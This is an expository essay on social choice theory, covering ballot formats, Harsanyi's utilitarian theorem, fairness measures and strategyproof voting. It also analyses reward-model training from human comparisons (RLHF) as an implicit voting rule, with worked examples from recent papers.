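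Participants who divided points were the most likely to fail a test of whether they remembered simple facts about their own vote. This supports the old argument that exact utilities are hard to report. However, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* notes that all the formats except ranking by value for money took similar amounts of time.

Voters also care about more than ease of use. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang and Hausladen (2023) report that participants preferred rankings and dividing points to simpler approval ballots. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* finds that voters in more than 150 real budgeting elections tended to spend longer on more complex ballots, which is some evidence that these ballots take more effort.

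The choice of ballot may matter less than the choice of rule. Fairstein and colleagues also tested the *method of equal shares*, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. This method funded almost the same projects whichever ballot the participants used, whereas the results of funding the most popular projects first depended much more on the ballot. But the researchers didn't know the participants' true utilities, so they couldn't tell how much welfare either method lost.

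For a city with ten or twenty projects, these results favor asking residents to approve a fixed number of them. They are weaker evidence about long lists or finer bands, where threshold ballots have their largest theoretical advantage, because both experiments used only one threshold and at most 20 alternatives.

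## Is total utility the right aim?

A group that can find the outcome with the greatest total utility still needs a reason to choose it. Early utilitarians did little to supply one. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told readers to add up an act's effects on everyone but never justified adding them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that starts from how people compare gambles.

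### From gambles to a sum

Suppose a resident likes a park best and an empty lot least, and finds a library exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the empty lot. If the park has utility 1 and the empty lot 0, the library has 0.7. According to *expected utility theory*, she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

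- Each person's evaluation of gambles follows expected utility theory.
- The group's evaluation of gambles follows it too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. This is the *Pareto principle*.

It follows that the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose Ann might win a bicycle and Bob a guitar. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both win or neither does. In another, it decides which of the two wins. Ann has a 50% chance of her bicycle either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his guitar, so by the Pareto principle the two gambles are equally good for the group. If W is the group's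 utility and W(neither) is 0, then

1/2 × W(both) = 1/2 × W(Ann only) + 1/2 × W(Bob only),

so W(both) is the sum of the other two. When Bob gets nothing in any case, the group must also rank Ann's gambles as she does, which makes W(Ann only) a fixed multiple of her own utility. The same goes for Bob. The fixed multiples are the weights.

Each premise has critics. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if there is only one prize, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But under the second premise, the group can't prefer the toss if it considers either winner equally good. The Pareto principle is doubtful when people disagree about probabilities, since two people may both favor a bet only because each is sure of winning it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend to such cases. Small departures from the Pareto principle matter less. *On the stability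 of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that nearly satisfies the principle must still come close to a weighted sum of utilities.

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because utilities derived from preferences over gambles needn't measure how well off people are. Suppose someone with w units of well-being has utility √w. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. The sum of utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise unit before decision theory, so measuring it by gambles resolves an ambiguity rather than replacing well-being with something else.

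For voting, the theorem's biggest gap is that it doesn't determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding impartiality, the principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. But that principle makes sense only if we can compare different people's well-being.

### Whose preference is stronger?

Multiplying all of a voter's utilities by 10 doesn't change her ranking, so we can't use rankings alone to compare utilities between voters.

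| | Raw utility for a | Raw utility for b | Unit-sum utility for a | Unit-sum utility for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alternative a has a clearly higher total in the raw numbers, but the unit-sum assumption produces a tie. If a is a wheelchair ramp that voter 1 needs to enter the building and b is a paint color that voter 2 slightly prefers, the tie leaves out the most important fact about the decision, which is how much more voter 1 has at stake. But if voter 1 merely describes her preferences more dramatically, the tie seems right.

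Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects the arguments for putting all voters' utilities on the same scale. The main one is that each voter should have an equal say, whereas a sum of raw utilities favors the voters whose utilities are largest. This is a good argument for equal political power, but it doesn't show that all voters have the same amount at stake.

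Some economists hold that comparing utilities between people is meaningless. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) answered that we make such comparisons whenever we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. We can be wrong, especially about people whose culture or tastes are very different from our own, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends them, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that if each such step counts the same, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. None of these comparisons can be made from a ranking alone, so the unit-sum assumption is a decision about how much each voter should count. It is easiest to defend when nobody obviously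 has more at stake than the others.

A common alternative is to give each voter's favorite utility 1 and her last choice 0. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow credited this idea to Abraham Kaplan. This scale also turns the example into a tie, but it can pick a different winner from the unit-sum assumption. Suppose three voters care only about a and four care only about b. On either scale, b wins by 4 to 3. Now add c, which the four voters like exactly as much as b. Their unit-sum utilities become 1/2 each for b and c, so b and c total 2 each and a wins with 3. On the 0-to-1 scale, b and c total 4 each, so both still beat a.

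The 0-to-1 scale also has weaknesses. If a voter values a at 10 and b at 0, adding an alternative that she values at −90 shrinks the difference between a and b from 1 to 0.1 on that scale. With only two alternatives, everyone who isn't indifferent has utilities 1 and 0, so the majority's choice always has the greatest total. The unit-sum assumption at least allows for a voter who slightly prefers a, with utilities 0.6 and 0.4.

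The unit-sum assumption also requires utilities to have a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to both of voter 1's utilities, they become 20 and 10. The difference between them is unchanged, but her unit-sum utilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the tie turns into a win for b. Harsanyi points out that maximizing a sum requires comparing only gains and losses between people, so it shouldn't matter where anyone's scale starts. Regret is a difference, so it doesn't depend on the zero point, but distortion is a ratio and does, even when everyone's units are comparable.

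Aziz found a reply that doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Suppose an outcome has a distortion of d under unit-sum utilities. Then no other outcome gives every voter more than d times as much utility, because the total would also be more than d times as large. This holds on any scale, since multiplying a voter's utilities by a constant doesn't change how many times better one outcome is for her than another. The reply is of little use when a rule chooses one winner deterministically, because no outcome is better for everyone than an alternative that someone ranks first. It is more informative about lotteries. Suppose ten friends each have a different favorite film, all like one other film just as much, and get nothing from the rest. Drawing one friend's favorite at random gives each of them only a tenth of the utility that the shared film would.

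### Fairness to minorities

A group could agree on a common scale for utility and still object to maximizing the total. When utility is additive, this can give a majority every place on a committee, as the coworkers' lunches showed, or all of a budget. Suppose a city divides its budget between a and b, and 90 residents value only a while 10 value only b. Total utility is greatest when a gets everything.

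*Nash welfare* replaces the sum of the voters' utilities with their product or, equivalently, their geometric mean. It is 0 if any voter's utility is 0. Multiplying one voter's utilities by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same and the voters' utilities don't need a common unit.

*Proportional fairness* measures what voters would gain by switching. For a lottery or budget division x and an alternative y, we divide each voter's utility for y by her utility for x, then average these ratios over all voters. The score of x is the largest such average over all y, and a score of 1 is perfect.

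| Share of the budget for a | Social welfare | Nash welfare | Proportional fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0 | infinite |
| 90% | 82 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

Dividing the money 90 to 10 is best by both measures of fairness, but it lowers total utility from 90 to 82. The minority also has no reason to take its tenth of the budget and spend it separately. Economists say such a division is in the *core*. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues show that a low score for proportional fairness guarantees approximate versions of both the core and the greatest Nash welfare.

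Fairer aims than total utility are easier to approximate from rankings. With m alternatives, the best lottery guarantees a distortion of order √m for total utility, but only of order log m for Nash welfare and proportional fairness. As the number of alternatives rises from 100 to 10,000, the upper bound rises from 20 to 200 for total utility, but only from 12.6 to 21.8 for the other two.

The reason is that rankings limit each voter's ratio separately. If a lottery has probability q of selecting y or something a voter ranks above y, her expected utility is at least q times her utility for y. Her ratio is therefore at most 1/q, however intense her preferences are, because the scale of her utilities cancels out. In contrast, the worst case for total utility combines voters who care intensely with others who are indifferent.

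Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues show that a good lottery exists by using a game like the one for stable lotteries. An attacker picks a lottery over alternatives, and the defender replies by mixing that lottery equally with a uniform one. Going down a voter's ranking, q rises from at least 1/(2m) to 1, so its natural logarithm increases by at most ln 2m. The attacker's expected score from that voter is at most 2 plus twice this increase, and therefore at most 2(1 + ln 2m).

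For the earlier profile of eleven voters, the fairest lottery selects a with probability 40%, b with 36% and c with just under 25%, and its score is at most 1.80 whatever the utilities. These probabilities are slightly closer to equal than the 44%, 35% and 21% given by the lottery that minimizes distortion for the sum of utilities.

These guarantees apply to shares of a budget or to chances before a draw. If the city can fund only one project, the ten residents still have a 90% chance of getting nothing. Some fair aims are also hard to reach from rankings. If the aim is to make the worst-off voter as well off as possible, even the best lottery has a distortion of order m.

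### Properties that voters expect

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues name another challenge: reconciling rules that optimize a number with the properties that voting theorists have traditionally asked for. *Monotonicity* means that a winner can't lose because some voters move it up on their ballots. *Consistency* means that if two groups of voters would each choose the same alternative, they also choose it when they vote together.

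The formula for regret shows that the regret-minimizing rule has neither property. Suppose seven voters rank b > a > c, seven rank c > a > b, one ranks a > b > c and one ranks a > c > b. For each choice, the table gives the largest possible loss in total utility, which is the regret times the number of voters.

| Voters | Loss if a wins | Loss if b wins | Loss if c wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
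| The 16 voters | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | a |
| The same 16, after two move a to the top | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 | c |
| 8 other voters | 3 | 4 | 4 | a |
| The original 16 and the 8 together | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | c |

In the second row, two of the voters who ranked b, a, c submit a, b, c instead. This doesn't reduce the loss if a wins, because a's strongest rival is c. But b is now second on those two ballots, where it could be worth at most 1/2 instead of 1, so choosing c over b risks a smaller loss. Moving a up on two ballots therefore makes it lose to c.

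In the third row, four voters rank the alternatives a, c, b, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a. These eight voters choose a, as do the original 16, but all 24 together choose c. This happens because c has a different strong rival in each group, and neither rival is as strong against c in the combined vote.

The distortion-minimizing rule isn't monotonic either. Suppose four voters rank d, b, a, c, ten rank b, a, c, d, ten rank a, b, c, d and thirteen rank c, a, b, d. Alternative a wins with a distortion of 6.20, against 6.23 for c. If one of the first four voters moves a above b, the distortion of c falls to 6.18 and c wins.

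Many voters would find this hard to accept, and telling them that the new winner has a smaller worst-case loss probably wouldn't help. But maximizing total utility doesn't require such behavior. Plurality is both monotonic and consistent, and it has the same worst-case regret and the same order of distortion as the optimal rules. The rules that maximize average welfare for a known distribution of utilities award fixed points for each position, so they have both properties too. The behavior comes from optimizing for the worst case separately on each profile.

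Lottery rules raise a different problem. Under the harmonic rule, ranking an alternative higher never lowers its chance of winning, but the uniform draw can select an alternative that everyone ranks last. Giving that alternative's probability to one that everyone prefers would avoid this, but can give voters a reason to lie about their rankings.

### When voters lie

All the guarantees so far assume that voters submit their true rankings. On the eleven ballots, plurality, regret and distortion all select a, the last choice of the four voters who rank b, c, a. If those four voters submit c, b, a instead, all three rules select c, which the four voters prefer to a.

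The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that clever design cannot avoid this. If a deterministic rule accepts every possible ranking, lets at least three alternatives win, and never lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking, then it is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets her favorite among the alternatives that can win. Even if every alternative can win, a dictatorship is a terrible rule for total utility. The dictator may be indifferent among the alternatives while everyone else wants the same losing one, so with 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives the distortion is 99,901.

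The harmonic rule, which chooses by lottery, is strategyproof. Its distortion is of order √(m log m), compared with √m for the best lotteries when voters are sincere. The extra factor grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, √(ln m) is about 2.1 for 100 alternatives and 3.7 for a million.

*Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) proves that no strategyproof rule can do better. The proof starts from an earlier result: any strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is a mixture of two kinds of rule. The first kind draws a voter at random and picks the alternative in position r on her ballot with a probability fixed for each r. The second draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them according to how many voters prefer each. With m alternatives, the second kind picks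 any given one with probability at most 2/m, so it hardly helps to find the best one.

That leaves the fixed probabilities for each position. For each r, Bhaskar and colleagues construct a profile in which the best alternative is in position r on some ballots and last on the others. A rule with lower distortion would have to give each position r in a long range a probability of at least 8/(r log m). These probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

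Bhaskar and colleagues also extend the rule to committees of k members with additive utility. Half the time, their version draws one member by harmonic scores and may fill the other places at random. Otherwise it draws the whole committee at random. The distortion is still of order √(m log m).

Honesty costs more under other aims.

| Aim | Best order of distortion, sincere voters | Best order for strategyproof rules |
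|---|---|---|
| Sum of unit-sum utilities | √m | √(m log m) |
| Sum, if each voter's favorite is worth 1 | √m | m^(2/3) |
| Proportional fairness | log m | between √m and √(m log m) |

Gibbard also proved that, with three or more alternatives, a strategyproof lottery that never selects an alternative when everyone prefers another must draw a voter at random, possibly with unequal chances, and select that voter's first choice. This rule, called random dictatorship, has distortion of order m√m. So no rule can be strategyproof, have low distortion and never select an alternative that everyone considers worse than another.

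Asking voters how strongly they prefer an alternative doesn't solve the problem. With two alternatives, a voter always wants her favorite to have the highest possible chance, so she would report whatever strength achieves that. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strategyproof rule for two alternatives can use only the rankings. The best such rule is a lottery that moderately favors the majority. If 64% of voters prefer a, it selects a with about 60% probability, for a distortion of 1.46.

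If voters are honest, the same researchers can get very close to the greatest total utility by using threshold approval ballots and giving each voter a separate random threshold between 0 and 1. A voter then approves an alternative worth 0.3 to her with probability 0.3, so with enough voters the approval counts closely follow the total utilities. But if a voter approves her favorite regardless of her threshold, it counts as if it were worth 1 to her.

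## Which voting rule is hidden in training on human comparisons?

Developers of language models also collect judgments that rank options but don't measure how strongly people prefer one to another. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training combines many of these choices into a single standard for good answers, so it has to settle disagreements between annotators, as a voting rule does.

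### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard steps:

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the one she prefers. Many annotators do this for many prompts.
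2. The developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a number called its reward. Responses that annotators tend to prefer should get higher rewards.
3. The language model then practices writing responses and learns to produce those with high rewards more often. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*. If responses x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), the chance that an annotator prefers x is

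σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely.

Fitting the reward model merges conflicting judgments. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, A's fitted reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That would be accurate if all annotators had the same values and each picked A 60% of the time. But the difference is the same if 60% would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. The reward model assigns each response only one number, so it can't represent the two groups.

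This does no harm for some prompts. RoboVote treated questions with a correct answer differently from questions of taste, and the same distinction applies here. If annotators disagree about whether a calculation is right, some of them are mistaken, and combining their judgments should reduce the error. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that this reasoning fails when people disagree because they have different values.

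### The argument for choosing the rule deliberately

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers combine conflicting feedback whether or not they use the theory, and the rule they choose can decide the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that a training objective can amount to a particular voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

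Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to make the rule explicit. A developer could ask a jury to rank the responses to each prompt, merge the rankings with a chosen voting rule, and fit the reward model to the result. Or she could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population.

The theory also helps to anticipate manipulation. Suppose three annotators rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first annotator can lower it to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median instead, the same false report has no effect, because the median stays at 6.

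Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing the voting rule deliberately will make systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. Their paper supports this with arguments but no experiments, and it leaves some basic questions open. One is whether everyone's judgments should count equally, as votes normally do in elections, since a developer might have good reason to give more weight to a doctor's judgment of medical advice.

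### Why the fitted reward ranks by Borda score

Under ideal conditions, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the responses to one prompt exactly as the Borda rule does. The conditions are that we know the exact share P(x, y) of annotators who prefer x to y for every pair of responses, that every pair counts equally, and that the reward model can give each response any number.

For a single pair with reward difference d = r(x) − r(y), the fit minimizes the loss

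−P(x, y) × ln σ(d) − (1 − P(x, y)) × ln σ(−d).

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − P(x, y), the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(x) changes the difference with every other response, so the slope of the total loss is the sum of these errors over all rivals of x. At the minimum the slope is zero. For every response x, therefore,

the sum of P(x, y) over all rivals y = the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all rivals y.

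Comparing x with itself counts as half a win, so including that comparison adds 1/2 to both sides. The right-hand side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a larger total on the left must have a higher reward. Subtracting the added half from that total and dividing by the number of rivals gives the Borda score.

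Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the ranking stays the same if the developer adds the usual small penalty on large rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the right-hand side, and that side still increases with r(x).

Suppose a user asks for a description of Paris. Response A is about art, B is about food, and C is a copy of B with a typing error. Of the annotators, 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. The Borda score is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for B and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for C. With A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C.

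| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit matches each response's total but gets the individual predictions wrong. It predicts that a majority prefers B to A, when a majority prefers A to B.

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability, so a response that does fairly well against many rivals can beat one that a narrow majority prefers to it. This can be a sensible compromise, but critics object that the rule favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

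### Majority labels lead to a different rule

Many developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. Every share in the proof then becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority, and the fitted reward ranks responses by Copeland's rule. In the example, A beats both B and C, so it gets the highest reward. When the majorities are fully consistent, as they are here, the rewards grow without limit unless the fit includes the penalty on large rewards.

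Majority labels also omit the size of each majority, so replacing individual votes with these labels to clean the data can change the winner. On the eleven ballots from the start, the majorities form a cycle in which each alternative wins once. Training on majority labels would give all three the same reward, while training on the individual votes would put b, the Borda winner, first.

### Near copies can change the winner

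Without C, response A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Adding C, a worse copy of B, puts B ahead of A, although no annotator has changed her mind about either. Every annotator prefers B to C, which raises B's Borda score from 0.4 to 0.7.

Under other rules, adding copies of an option can hurt the original. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, its supporters may split into two groups of 26%, and the Indian restaurant then wins a plurality vote.

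Restaurants rarely have near copies, but a language model asked the same question several times often gives the same answer in slightly different words. The number of versions depends on how the developer sampled the responses, not on what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

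Suppose the space is a unit square and the responses are at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a response at (0.9, 1), close to the third corner, it takes most of the third response's area. The new response gets a weight of about 0.395, and the third response's weight drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

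This restores the winner in the following example. Suppose 70% of annotators rank A, B, C and 30% rank B, C, A, where C is now a poor response unlike B. We then add a near copy of C, and annotators split evenly between the two versions. The table counts each response's comparison with itself as half a win.

| Responses in the data | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.63 | 0.60 |
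| A, B, C and a near copy of C | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The same four, weighted 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The weights make the two versions of C count as one response, so A is ahead again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a response changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the response is close enough to an existing one.

The proof assumes that each annotator's rewards change gradually with distance, so that annotators split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses. But everyone prefers B to C, the copy with the typing error. With weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, B would still lead A by 0.575 to 0.55, so the method can fail when everyone notices a small difference between two responses.

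The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and which space of possible responses she assumes. Halpern and colleagues note that she no longer has to find duplicates, but she must decide when two responses count as close. A poor measure may treat two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as close.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added near copies. With the weights, adding the copies hardly changed the averages. The test shows that near copies can matter, but it used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it can't show how often they matter in real training data.

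### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers x to y, x has the higher Borda score. A reward model that can give each response any reward therefore respects unanimous preferences. But a real reward model has to assign rewards to responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates them from features of the text. Changing its parameters to fit one comparison also changes the rewards it gives other responses.

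Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a *linear* reward. Each response has a fixed list of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In practice the features can come from a pretrained language model, and the developer then fits only the weights. Suppose the features are detail and clarity. For 70% of annotators, each unit of either feature is worth 1. The other 30% also value clarity, at 1/2 per unit, but dislike detail, which is worth −1 per unit to them.

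| Response | Detail | Clarity | Worth to the 70% | Worth to the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 | 6 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| F | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F is slightly clearer than G and otherwise the same, so all annotators prefer it. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit gives F the lower reward, because the best-fitting weights are about 0.49 for detail and −0.13 for clarity.

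The negative weight on clarity comes from the other comparisons. E has one more unit of detail than G, and 70% prefer it. D has two more units of detail than E, but again only 70% prefer it, so its lead in reward should be no larger. A linear reward adds the same amount for each unit of detail, so the fit lowers D's reward by penalizing clarity, since D has by far the most. The comparison of F with G favors a positive weight, but the two differ so little that ranking them wrongly raises the loss on that pair only from 0.693, the value for a tie, to 0.706.

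Ge and colleagues prove that such reversals of a unanimous preference are possible for every loss function in a broad class that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Any rule that outputs a linear reward can produce them even if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks of any fixed width with one layer between input and output. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. But their counterexamples use more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A model flexible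 enough to give each compared response any score would rank the responses by Borda score and respect unanimity, so the risk depends on how much varied data the model has to fit.

### Repairing unanimity

Ge and colleagues design a rule that always respects unanimous preferences. It fills a ranking from the top, giving each place to the eligible response with the most pairwise majority wins. A response is eligible if some linear reward could put it in that place without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can express. However, it assumes that each annotator's ranking follows from a linear reward.

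Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method but change the data. In the example, the comparison of F with G had little influence because the two responses are similar. If we rescale all the differences between responses to the same length before fitting, clarity gets a positive weight and F beats G. Equal lengths don't always guarantee that a linear reward respects unanimity, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does if the comparisons also cover all directions in the feature space evenly. Real data won't meet this condition exactly, and even if it did, the reward could still contradict consistent majorities.

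Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead allow a small correction to each response's linear reward. They look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. New responses have no corrections, so a second version of the method also reduces the errors of the linear part alone. On one set of real preference data, this linear part violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the standard fit.

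Halpern and colleagues concede that large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly in practice, but they regard unanimity as a minimum standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should surely get the higher reward.

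### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

A voter can usually consider every alternative on an election's fixed list, but annotators compare only a few of the practically unlimited possible responses to a prompt. The reward model has to generalize from those responses to new ones, from the prompts in the data to others, and from the annotators to everyone who will use the system. The proof about Borda scores covers only combining votes, and the failures of unanimity show that its guarantees can disappear once the model has to generalize.

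In training on human comparisons, the Borda score doesn't have its usual meaning, because it measures how a response does against the other responses in the data. If the developer samples responses from a different model, the scores can change even though people's preferences haven't.

People use the language model trained on the reward model, and this training can greatly magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(s × reward), where s is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add to 1. Suppose the three descriptions of Paris start with equal probabilities. If s is 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. If s is 10, it gives B more than 95% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. If the data had contained only A and B, with equal starting probabilities, training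 with s = 10 would have produced A 98% of the time.

The result also depends on the original model's probabilities. Training raises the probability of the highest-reward response by the largest factor, but that response may remain rare if the original model almost never wrote it. So even if a reward model ranks responses exactly as a good voting rule would, the language model may not choose the responses that rule would. *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single reward and trains toward a policy (a way of choosing responses) that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparison.

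It may therefore make more sense to treat whole models as the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) judge a model by how much each person gains from its choices in use, compared with choosing at random between the same options. If everyone's utility is linear in the same features, a short list of numbers, called the model's *impact*, is enough to calculate each person's gain. A single model can match the average of two models' impacts, at least approximately.

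This lets developers use results about voting directly. For example, drawing one person at random and deploying her ideal model is strategyproof, as random dictatorship is in an election. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can have the same average impact as this random draw. The developer would still need to know each person's preferences and the kinds of choices the model will face.

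## How much average utility does training on comparisons lose?

A developer usually wants people to find her language model useful, so we can judge a training method by how much utility users get on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply distortion to this problem by comparing the trained model with the best one the developer could have produced if she had known every user's utilities.

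Their analysis covers one prompt and a fixed list of m responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and her utilities don't have to add up to 1. When she compares x with y, she picks x with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The *inverse temperature* β measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and it is the same for all users. RLHF fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, whereas here each user has her own. The developer may get only one comparison from each user, but there are so many users that she knows what share of choices x wins against y, for every pair.

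The trained policy also has to stay close to a reference model, usually the model before this training. Distortion is the average utility of the best policy that meets this requirement divided by that of the trained policy, for whichever possible population of users makes this ratio largest.

### Random choices show some intensity

Unlike rankings, the shares in this model contain some information about how strong preferences are, because a user with a slight preference often picks the response she likes less. The table shows how often a user picks the response she prefers, and the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

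| β | Utilities 1 and 0 | Utilities 0.1 and 0 | Best possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 61% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% | 5.00 |

This guarantee depends on β but not on the number of responses, whereas with complete rankings even the best lottery has a distortion of order √m. As β grows, choices become as predictable as rankings and the guarantee gets worse without limit. When β is low, the distortion is close to 1, but the choices are so noisy that the developer needs many more of them.

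Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which means a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. They consider the resulting 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

### Why comparisons can't identify average utility

If σ were a straight line, x's share of the choices against y would be 1/2 plus a fixed multiple of the difference in their average utilities. The developer could then find the best response from the shares alone. But σ flattens out, so a utility difference of 1 moves a user's choice probability much less than ten times as far from 1/2 as a difference of 0.1 does.

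Suppose β is 5 and users fall into two groups.

| Share of users | Utility for a | Utility for every other response | Chance of picking a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |

Overall, a wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, because each user values them equally. Each response therefore has an even chance of winning any comparison, just as it would if everyone were indifferent or if another response were in a's position. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.20, while the others have 0.08.

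With 100 responses, any method must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less, and that one could be the special response. The distortion is then about 2.45. It approaches 2.53 as the list gets longer and the majority's utility, here 0.1, gets smaller.

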